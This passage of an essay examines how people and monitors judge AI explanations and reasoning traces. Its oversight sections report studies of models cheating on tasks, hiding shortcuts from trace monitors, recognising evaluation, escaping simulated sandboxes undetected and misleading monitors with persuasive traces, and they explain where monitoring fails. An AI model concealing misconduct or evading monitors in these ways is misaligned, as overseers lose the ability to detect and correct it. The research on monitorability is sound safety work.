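Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets these results as a difference between features that make an answer easier to check and features that make it seem more authoritative. However, three explanations are a small sample, and a wrong explanation can be consistent.

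Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested explanations designed to mislead. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3.

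A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. So the verdict did most of the damage and the explanation made it worse. Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did, although an honest explanation has less to change if the reader is already right. (The trivia results may be less reliable. One published example counts it as true that an aircraft's black box is black, when these boxes are in fact orange.)

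Participants were less inclined to believe a false headline when the explanation, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. This flaw made no significant difference for true headlines. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

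Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers during a problem-solving task. As they pushed back harder, the model's replies defended those answers more intensely. The consultants would have done better to check the answers against evidence from outside the conversation.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Two widely quoted figures from *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people catch more than twice as many AI errors when they see probabilities as when they read a fluent explanation. The paper reports three experiments with university students in science and engineering. In the first two, participants solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from eight options.

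In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that affected the answer. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their average confidence barely changed, going from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. After the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81 and their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0% after the explanation, a change too small to mean much.

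In the second experiment, 100 people, divided into five groups, each solved ten puzzles. The AI was wrong on four of them, so its own accuracy was 60%. People without AI help were right 24.6% of the time. Accuracy was 53.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, 55.0% with a heat map, 57.0% with a written explanation and 60.5% with probabilities.

The widely quoted figures measure how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. They did so 16.2% of the time with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers from the AI, so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80.

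The original paper reported a highly significant difference in recovery, but the test statistic was identical to the one for accuracy, which suggests a mistake. The test also covered six groups, apparently including people who had no AI answer to recover from. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that a revision on 18 August kept both percentages but found no significant difference in recovery across the four groups with AI support (p = .055). If the kinds of support made no real difference, results at least this uneven would occur about 5.5% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The revision also dropped "persuasion paradox" from the title and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere. A study with 20 people per group could easily miss a real difference, so the revised result does not show that explanations and probabilities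 work equally well.

Another reason for caution is that people in the probability group saw a probability for each of the eight options, rather than a single confidence figure. These probabilities came from a different AI model from the one that wrote the explanations. If the AI gave its own answer 40% and another option 35%, a participant could see which alternative to try. That would help her recover more than learning only that the AI was unsure. Failing to recover also does not always mean following the AI, since some participants may have rejected its answer and chosen another wrong one.

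In the third experiment, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was again right on six. The table compares the results with those for the two puzzle groups.

| Task and support | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
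| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the model's explanation did best on every measure and were the only group to beat the AI. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader told that an argument confuses correlation with causation can check the argument directly, but she has to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The two tasks also differed in the model, the explanations and the probabilities, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

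The LSAT probabilities may have been unhelpful because they were often very high for wrong answers. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* found a similar problem with confidence scores that did not match how often the AI was right. These scores raised accuracy by only about 2%, and people tended to accept wrong recommendations when the stated confidence was high.

### When readers can check the explanation

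The LSAT result fits an earlier theory about why people over-rely on AI. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles, they argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they could gain from it. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and financial rewards all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as showing that explanations can stop people from accepting wrong suggestions only if the explanations make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI.

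An explanation can help people check an AI's answer faster and still lead them to trust the AI too much. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who had only a source document with people who also had either relevant passages from it or a model's explanation. With either addition, people judged whether an AI answer was true more quickly and no less accurately, but the explanation increased their reliance on the AI, while the passages reduced it.

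People don't always check an AI's answer, even when they easily could. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people short passages, each with a question and an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants also saw highlighted words or a written explanation, from either a person or a machine. With the passage in front of them, participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers (48%) and 515 of the 544 right ones (95%).

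That study suggested that helpful explanations pose a dilemma because they lower performance when they support a wrong answer, but its evidence for this is weak. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to performance, and people without explanations did about as well as those with the best ones. Participants who trusted the AI more, or found its explanations more helpful, tended to perform worse. But half of the answers were wrong, so suspicious participants would have had an advantage regardless of the explanations.

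In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied readers who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem. The participants were high-school graduates in five groups of 25, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. The table's rates for wrong answers were calculated from the study's other figures.

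| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but uninformative, and that only arguments for and against help. The table supports the second claim better than the first. Readers who saw both sides accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than readers who saw only the answer. But the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2, and it led to just as many correct judgments. The study's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for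 people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. The groups were small, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

Still, presenting arguments on both sides seems a promising way to help a reader who cannot check an answer. It was the most useful format for people who were not confident they could solve the problem, while those who knew more benefited most from traces and summaries. A one-sided explanation leaves readers to think of objections themselves, which a novice may not be able to do.

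### How readers ought to respond

These findings describe how people form beliefs and do not by themselves show that people ought to trust AI systems less. Researchers include many wrong answers to see how people respond to them. If half the answers in an experiment are wrong, someone who accepts them all will be wrong half the time, but would be wrong only 2% of the time with a system that is right 98% of the time. The experiments therefore do not show how often AI explanations mislead people in ordinary use.

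People can also lose accuracy by rejecting a model's answer. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. These readers were poor at judging the model, but they would have done slightly better on those questions by following it. It would still be unreasonable to believe an answer that is right 39% of the time, but a person who has to choose an option can pick the most likely one without believing it.

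General warnings about AI advice may not help people judge when to rely on it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people received advice from a language model on LSAT questions and on estimating numbers from images. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that only implied the answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to make people better at relying on the advice when they should. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on it.

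For a reductionist, the results are mainly a reason to look for grounds outside the explanation. Reading the explanation did little to help most people tell right answers from wrong ones, but a test record could still give them good reason to trust the system. The results are a bigger problem for non-reductionists who expect a hearer to stay alert for defeaters, because readers caught some contradictions and bad inferences but accepted many explanations that were coherent and wrong. A non-reductionist could reply that a reader needs only to have no undefeated defeater, and that missing an error she could not have detected does not make her unreasonable, but this would not make her belief any more likely to be true.

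### Whether a known tendency to over-trust is a defeater

Suppose the patient with the heart-disease diagnosis becomes more confident in it after reading the model's explanation, and then learns about these experiments. Explanations often make readers more confident even when the answer is wrong, so she now has a reason to doubt that her extra confidence reflects anything about her heart. But the experiments are not evidence that her heart is healthy. News that a laboratory had swapped two patients' scans would have a similar effect.

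The experiments remove much less of her justification than the swapped scans would. If she knows that the model is right for 80% of similar patients, she can still be 80% confident. She should give up the extra confidence she gained from finding the explanation convincing, unless she has evidence that explanations for wrong diagnoses convince her less often than explanations for correct ones, as the earlier calculation requires. Over-trust is therefore a partial defeater, but it may leave very little justification for a reader who has only the explanation.

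These findings concern average readers. She may be more careful than most, but she would need better evidence of that than her own impression. Danry and colleagues found that people who thought they knew the topic were, if anything, easier to deceive about false headlines.

The variation in people's tendency to over-trust AI explanations is more telling. People recovered from more errors when they had explanations of LSAT questions, so the general claim that people over-trust AI explanations does not count equally against every explanation. How much it counts against a particular one depends on how well similar readers do with similar explanations. A cardiologist who can compare the explanation with the tracing is like the LSAT participants, while the patient, who cannot read the tracing, is more like someone with an engineering problem she cannot solve.

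Learning that fluency sways people defeats only the support that fluency seemed to give a belief. The argument therefore need not undermine most of what we learn from one another, even though fluent human experts sway people too. A patient who believes her doctor usually has other grounds, such as the doctor's training and the fact that colleagues can review the doctor's work. A reader who has comparable evidence about an AI system can also keep her belief.

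Most readers have never heard of these experiments, but some philosophers hold that a belief can be defeated by what the person would have believed if she had inquired as she should. A hospital official choosing a diagnostic system should find out how doctors respond to its explanations, especially the wrong ones, so the findings may count against her trust even if she never looked for them. It would be harsh to expect a patient to make the same inquiry.

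These experiments mostly measured whether people believed an AI's answers, and they provide little evidence on whether readers can recognise a false claim about how the AI reached an answer. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and others in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. This is a particular problem for the claim that the patient's age played no part, because even a cardiologist cannot check it against the tracing.

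## Explanations as evidence in the oversight of AI systems

The hospital official wants to know what influenced a diagnosis. Companies that build and test AI systems have a related but more urgent concern. They look in a model's reasoning traces for signs that it is doing something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a task or working around a security restriction. The model doesn't offer these traces to anyone as an explanation, so a reader's grounds for believing them differ from a patient's grounds for believing a model's answer to her question.

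### How monitors read reasoning traces

People cannot read everything AI agents write, so the reader is usually another AI model, called a monitor. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use such monitors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads the trace and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the model's response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

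Reasoning traces sometimes contain open descriptions of a model's misconduct, even though its final output may look normal. Korbak and colleagues cite traces with remarks such as "Let's hack", and one in which a model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading traces as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call this monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

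Korbak and colleagues, some 40 researchers from rival companies and other institutions, give two reasons why traces may reveal misconduct. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to. The need arises because nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token. A longer calculation has to continue at the next token, and the only way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write it down. The trace therefore serves as working memory. If serious misconduct takes a lot of planning, some of that planning should appear in the text, which people can generally read at present.

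A model's need to write out its reasoning is a better basis for monitoring than its tendency to do so, because the tendency could change with the next model. But the need guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears. A trace could contain the innocent part of a plan and omit the rest, and some harmful actions take too little planning to require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept both points and add that an innocent-looking trace is not strong evidence that the model is safe if the task did not require written reasoning.

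A trace can also be clear without accurately recording how the system reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a trace and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It treats faithfulness as a separate matter. A student who copies an answer and then writes out a clear, complete proof would do well on both measures.

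### Overhearing and being told

A monitor reading a trace is more like an eavesdropper than an intended audience. This matters on the assurance view of testimony, because the monitor receives no assurance. Critics of that view describe an eavesdropper who at least overhears one person assuring another, but a trace assures nobody. A defender of the assurance view would therefore treat the trace as evidence, like a fingerprint.

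A default right to believe what people say does not fit a trace well either, because working notes contain many statements their writer does not accept. A model may write that it could alter the test file and then reject the idea two lines later. The diagnostic model may write that the patient has an inflamed heart lining to see what would follow. A monitor that took each line at face value would misread both traces, so it has to work out which ideas the model only considered and which it acted on.

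If the aim is reliability, though, text addressed to no one may be better evidence than a statement to a listener. People usually lie to affect what someone else thinks, so there is less reason to doubt the sincerity of a note whose writer expected no readers. Historians value private letters and diaries partly for this reason.

Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about models without attributing sincerity to them. Developers reward a model's outputs for seeming helpful and harmless, so those outputs are unlikely to reveal an intention to misbehave. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for reaching a good final answer and do not grade its reasoning trace, so the trace can contain what training has taught the model to leave out of its outputs.

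Competence, which Fricker also requires of a trustworthy speaker, is still a problem, because the hint experiments showed that traces often omit what influenced an answer. But a monitor looking for misconduct does not need a full account. A trace also affects what the model does next, so a line such as "Let's hack" is like an item on a shopping list, which helps determine what the shopper buys rather than recording what she bought. Someone who finds the list can predict her purchases fairly well without knowing why she likes the things on it.

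Reading a model's reasoning traces does not always reveal more than questioning it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for cheating, by which it means pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they often did not mention it in their traces.

Overheard remarks are also less useful if the speaker knows about the listener. A Chinese press account of AISI's later work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a trace in which Argon decided against an attack because it would become famous in a research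 paper as a deceptive AI. That was the right decision, but the stated reason gives little idea of what Argon would do if it expected nobody to find out.

If a model knows that someone will read its trace, the trace still isn't testimony, because the model isn't inviting anyone to rely on what it writes. The monitor then loses the main advantage of overhearing without gaining any assurance from the model.

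### When training rewards how a trace reads

Training can have a similar effect even when a model has no information that its reasoning traces are monitored. If a developer penalises traces that mention cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and a monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed these.

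A developer might not notice that training has taught a model to hide its misconduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks, and a monitor reading the traces flags 80 of these and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. The chance that an unflagged task involved misconduct is then about 0.2%, compared with 1% across all tasks. Suppose training then teaches the model to leave most of its misconduct out of the trace, so that the monitor catches only 20 of the 100 cases while still wrongly flagging 99 tasks. The chance of misconduct in an unflagged task rises to about 0.8%, so a clean trace provides almost no reassurance. But the total number of flags has fallen from 179 to 119, so the developer may think that the model has improved.

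Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company adds that it avoids training models directly against its monitors or using the monitors' findings as a training signal. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot keep training from affecting the trace altogether. Korbak and colleagues list several indirect routes:

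- The same parts of a model may write both the trace and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good can change how the trace reads.
- People who rate answers may also see the traces and prefer answers with agreeable ones.
- Developers may use a monitor to find and fix tasks on which models cheat, which over several training runs could favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice.

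They are also undecided about whether companies should show traces to users. Users could report problems, but a company that published its models' traces would be under pressure to make them look safe, if only to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. The patient might like to read the diagnostic model's trace, but if the developer polished it for patients, it would become worse evidence for the hospital official.

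Korbak and colleagues think that training on traces to reward good reasoning might make some models behave much better, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange. But it is hard to tell whether the model has learned to reason well or to write what a good reasoner would write. Google could tell the difference only because it had a way to detect shortcuts that the model did not mention.

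### Evidence that monitoring is becoming harder

Even a developer who never trains on reasoning traces may find them less informative over time. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. If so, as pre-training improves, models have to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

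The outlook for monitoring models' reasoning changed quickly in 2026. In January, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warned that technical and commercial pressures could make such monitoring impossible. A few months later, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties AISI tracks were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

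Models can now do more without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems in this way that would take a strong competitor in school mathematics contests about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Models have also become better at controlling what they write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when OpenAI told Astra to modify its reasoning in some way, the model complied in 60.9% of cases with traces of moderate length. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, complied in only 1.7% and 16.1% of such cases. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when researchers told it that someone was monitoring its trace.

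In its own report on the model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misconduct than earlier models' traces did. But Astra also seemed to behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol in some respects, receiving about half as many of the more serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These two findings are hard to interpret together because a model that writes less about its misconduct will receive fewer warnings, to the extent that the warnings depend on what it writes.

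Developers could rely more on watching what models do, but AISI's results are discouraging here too. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, was 32%. The version of Mythos tested had no safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of its runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

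Most of these tests measure what models can do when researchers ask or provoke them, and AISI has no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that Astra had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Argon could often evade a monitor that read its trace, but that doing so made it worse at hard tasks. This suggests that Argon still needed to write out some of its reasoning. AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

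AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 people from companies, government, charities and universities. The interviewees disagreed about whether new designs that reason entirely in internal states will replace those that reason in text, and about whether watching a system's actions would be enough to prevent harm. The report identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse and warns that some losses could go unnoticed, because nobody routinely measures many of the properties that oversight depends on.

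### When a trace misleads the monitor

Traces may contain too little, but they can also persuade a monitor that nothing is wrong. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor of GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts the result from OpenAI's system card, a published report on a model's safety tests. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full traces.

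An ideal monitor would not do worse on average with more information, because it could ignore whatever did not help. The decline therefore suggests a weakness in this monitor. It may have accepted the reasons in the trace, as many people did in the experiments on AI explanations, or the extra text may have distracted it. The system card does not explain the decline or give the number of records, and the two percentages do not show whether the monitor also raised fewer false alarms.

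AISI also suggests that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so a monitor might accept a trace because it would have produced similar reasoning. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's models, which AISI believes made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

In other tests, traces helped monitors by revealing problems that were invisible in the actions alone. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. It would be sensible to have one monitor judge the actions before another reads the trace, and to let the trace add suspicions but not remove them, however persuasive it is. This would probably produce more false alarms, but Korbak and colleagues point out that these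 are tolerable where it is easy to ask the model for another response.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

A company that publishes its model's traces might claim that the model is transparent and therefore easier to oversee. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that such a claim runs together four properties:

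- **Reasoning visibility** means that an observer has access to some record of the model's reasoning.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness** means that the record reflects the computation that produced the output.
- **Behavioural monitorability** means that a particular kind of monitor can detect the behaviour in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer.
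- **Mechanistic localizability** means that researchers can find a compact part of the model where an intervention changes the behaviour predictably.

Which record the observer sees also matters. Li and colleagues distinguish the model's internal computation, its raw trace, a summary of the trace, and the explanation that a user reads. A summary may leave out hesitations and corrections that a monitor would need to judge how sure the model was. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The patient usually sees only the final explanation, so even good evidence about raw traces may not apply to what she reads.

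In their first case study, the researchers examined whether a monitor's failure shows that a trace is unfaithful. Three open-weight models analysed code for security flaws. In one of them, DeepSeek-14B, the researchers found an activation pattern associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the state described in the trace affected the answer, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

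A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each juror was given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B, they agreed with the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have agreed 53% of the time. In one case, the model claimed that a certain character in the input would make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. All three jurors accepted the analysis, although the material they were given was enough to reveal the mistake. Two human reviewers rejected it because the program would have stopped at that character.

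The second study addresses the reverse question, whether a monitor's success shows that anyone understands the behaviour. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions that included a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer. In a selected set of 22 cases, a monitor with the answer key correctly identified every time whether the endorsement had changed the model's answer. But all seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the change failed. The traces mentioned the professor in 73% of the selected cases, but this does not establish that the professor influenced the model in the way the traces described.

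Neither study is as strong as the general argument. In the first study, the researchers deliberately chose security cases that monitors tended to get wrong, and they had little evidence that the traces were faithful. In the second, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is not evidence of the traces' value. But the distinction does not depend on these results. A monitor can misjudge a perfectly faithful trace because it lacks the knowledge to follow it, just as a patient can misjudge a cardiologist's honest account. A monitor can also detect misconduct from a trace that is wrong about what caused the misconduct.

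Davies and Bearman also describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, with a published indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem at once, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken link. Their scheme is meant to detect when a model has become harder to monitor, whereas Li and colleagues want to limit what anyone may conclude from a particular test.

### A licensing statement for the heart-disease system

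Li and colleagues propose that every claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should come with a "licensing statement". The statement names the property claimed, the text or internal data examined, and each link in the chain from the model to the monitor. It marks each link as supported by tests, tested but unsupported, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported, and not licensed if any of them is tested but unsupported. If some of those links are assumed and the rest are supported, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should describe how to test the assumptions.

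The following statement applies this scheme to the diagnostic model, using invented results. The hospital has tested whether the model's explanations are right about the influence of age and whether they help cardiologists catch wrong diagnoses.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | (i) To know whether age affected a diagnosis; (ii) to help doctors catch wrong diagnoses |
| Property claimed | (i) Faithfulness of the claim about age; (ii) monitorability of wrong diagnoses |
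| Scope | One version of the model, with adult patients' records from one hospital |
| Text examined | The explanation that users see, which the model writes after its diagnosis |
| Tests and comparisons | (i) Change only the age in 1,000 records, and compare records whose explanations deny its influence with all records; (ii) ask cardiologists to judge 200 new diagnoses, half of them wrong, with and without explanations |
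| Link from model to explanation | **Tested, unsupported.** The diagnosis changed in 140 of the 900 records whose explanations denied that age mattered (15.6%), and in 160 of all 1,000 (16%) |
| Link from explanation to cardiologist | **Tested, supported.** With the tracing in front of them, cardiologists caught 75 of 100 wrong diagnoses with explanations and 55 without, and raised no more false alarms |
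| Link from explanation to emergency doctor | **Assumed.** The hospital could repeat the second test with emergency doctors |
| Licensed | Cardiologists may use the explanations, together with the tracing, to look for wrong diagnoses in cases like these |
| Conditionally licensed | Emergency doctors may use them in the same way, if the assumption about them holds |
| Not licensed | Telling a patient or the hospital official that her age played no part |

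The statement lets the hospital rely on the explanations for one purpose, but not as grounds for believing the diagnosis. For that, the hospital would need the model's test record.

The scheme uses "unsupported" both for claims that a test could not settle and for claims that a test found to be wrong, as the age test did for many of these explanations, and a reader would want to know which. The scheme also sets no standard for how much evidence counts as support. In Li and colleagues' example, a university may use a monitor to flag answers that a misleading appeal to authority has changed, because the monitor was right in 22 of 22 cases. But the monitor had the answer key, and a university with the answer key could find the wrong answers without the monitor.

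Such a statement is also a way to vouch for a system in writing and give the grounds, so that others can dispute them. Its value depends on someone keeping it up to date, because the results apply only to the version that the hospital tested.

### Explanations for people who want to object

People affected by an automated decision may need an explanation to challenge it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her finances inadequate. The court held that European data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, so that she could contest the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different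 data would have changed the result might be. She can use such an explanation without trusting it, by pointing out that a figure is wrong or a criterion is unfair. But the explanation must be accurate, because a false one would lead her to dispute something that had made no difference. Someone with access to the system can check the kind of explanation the court suggested by changing the data and running the assessment again.
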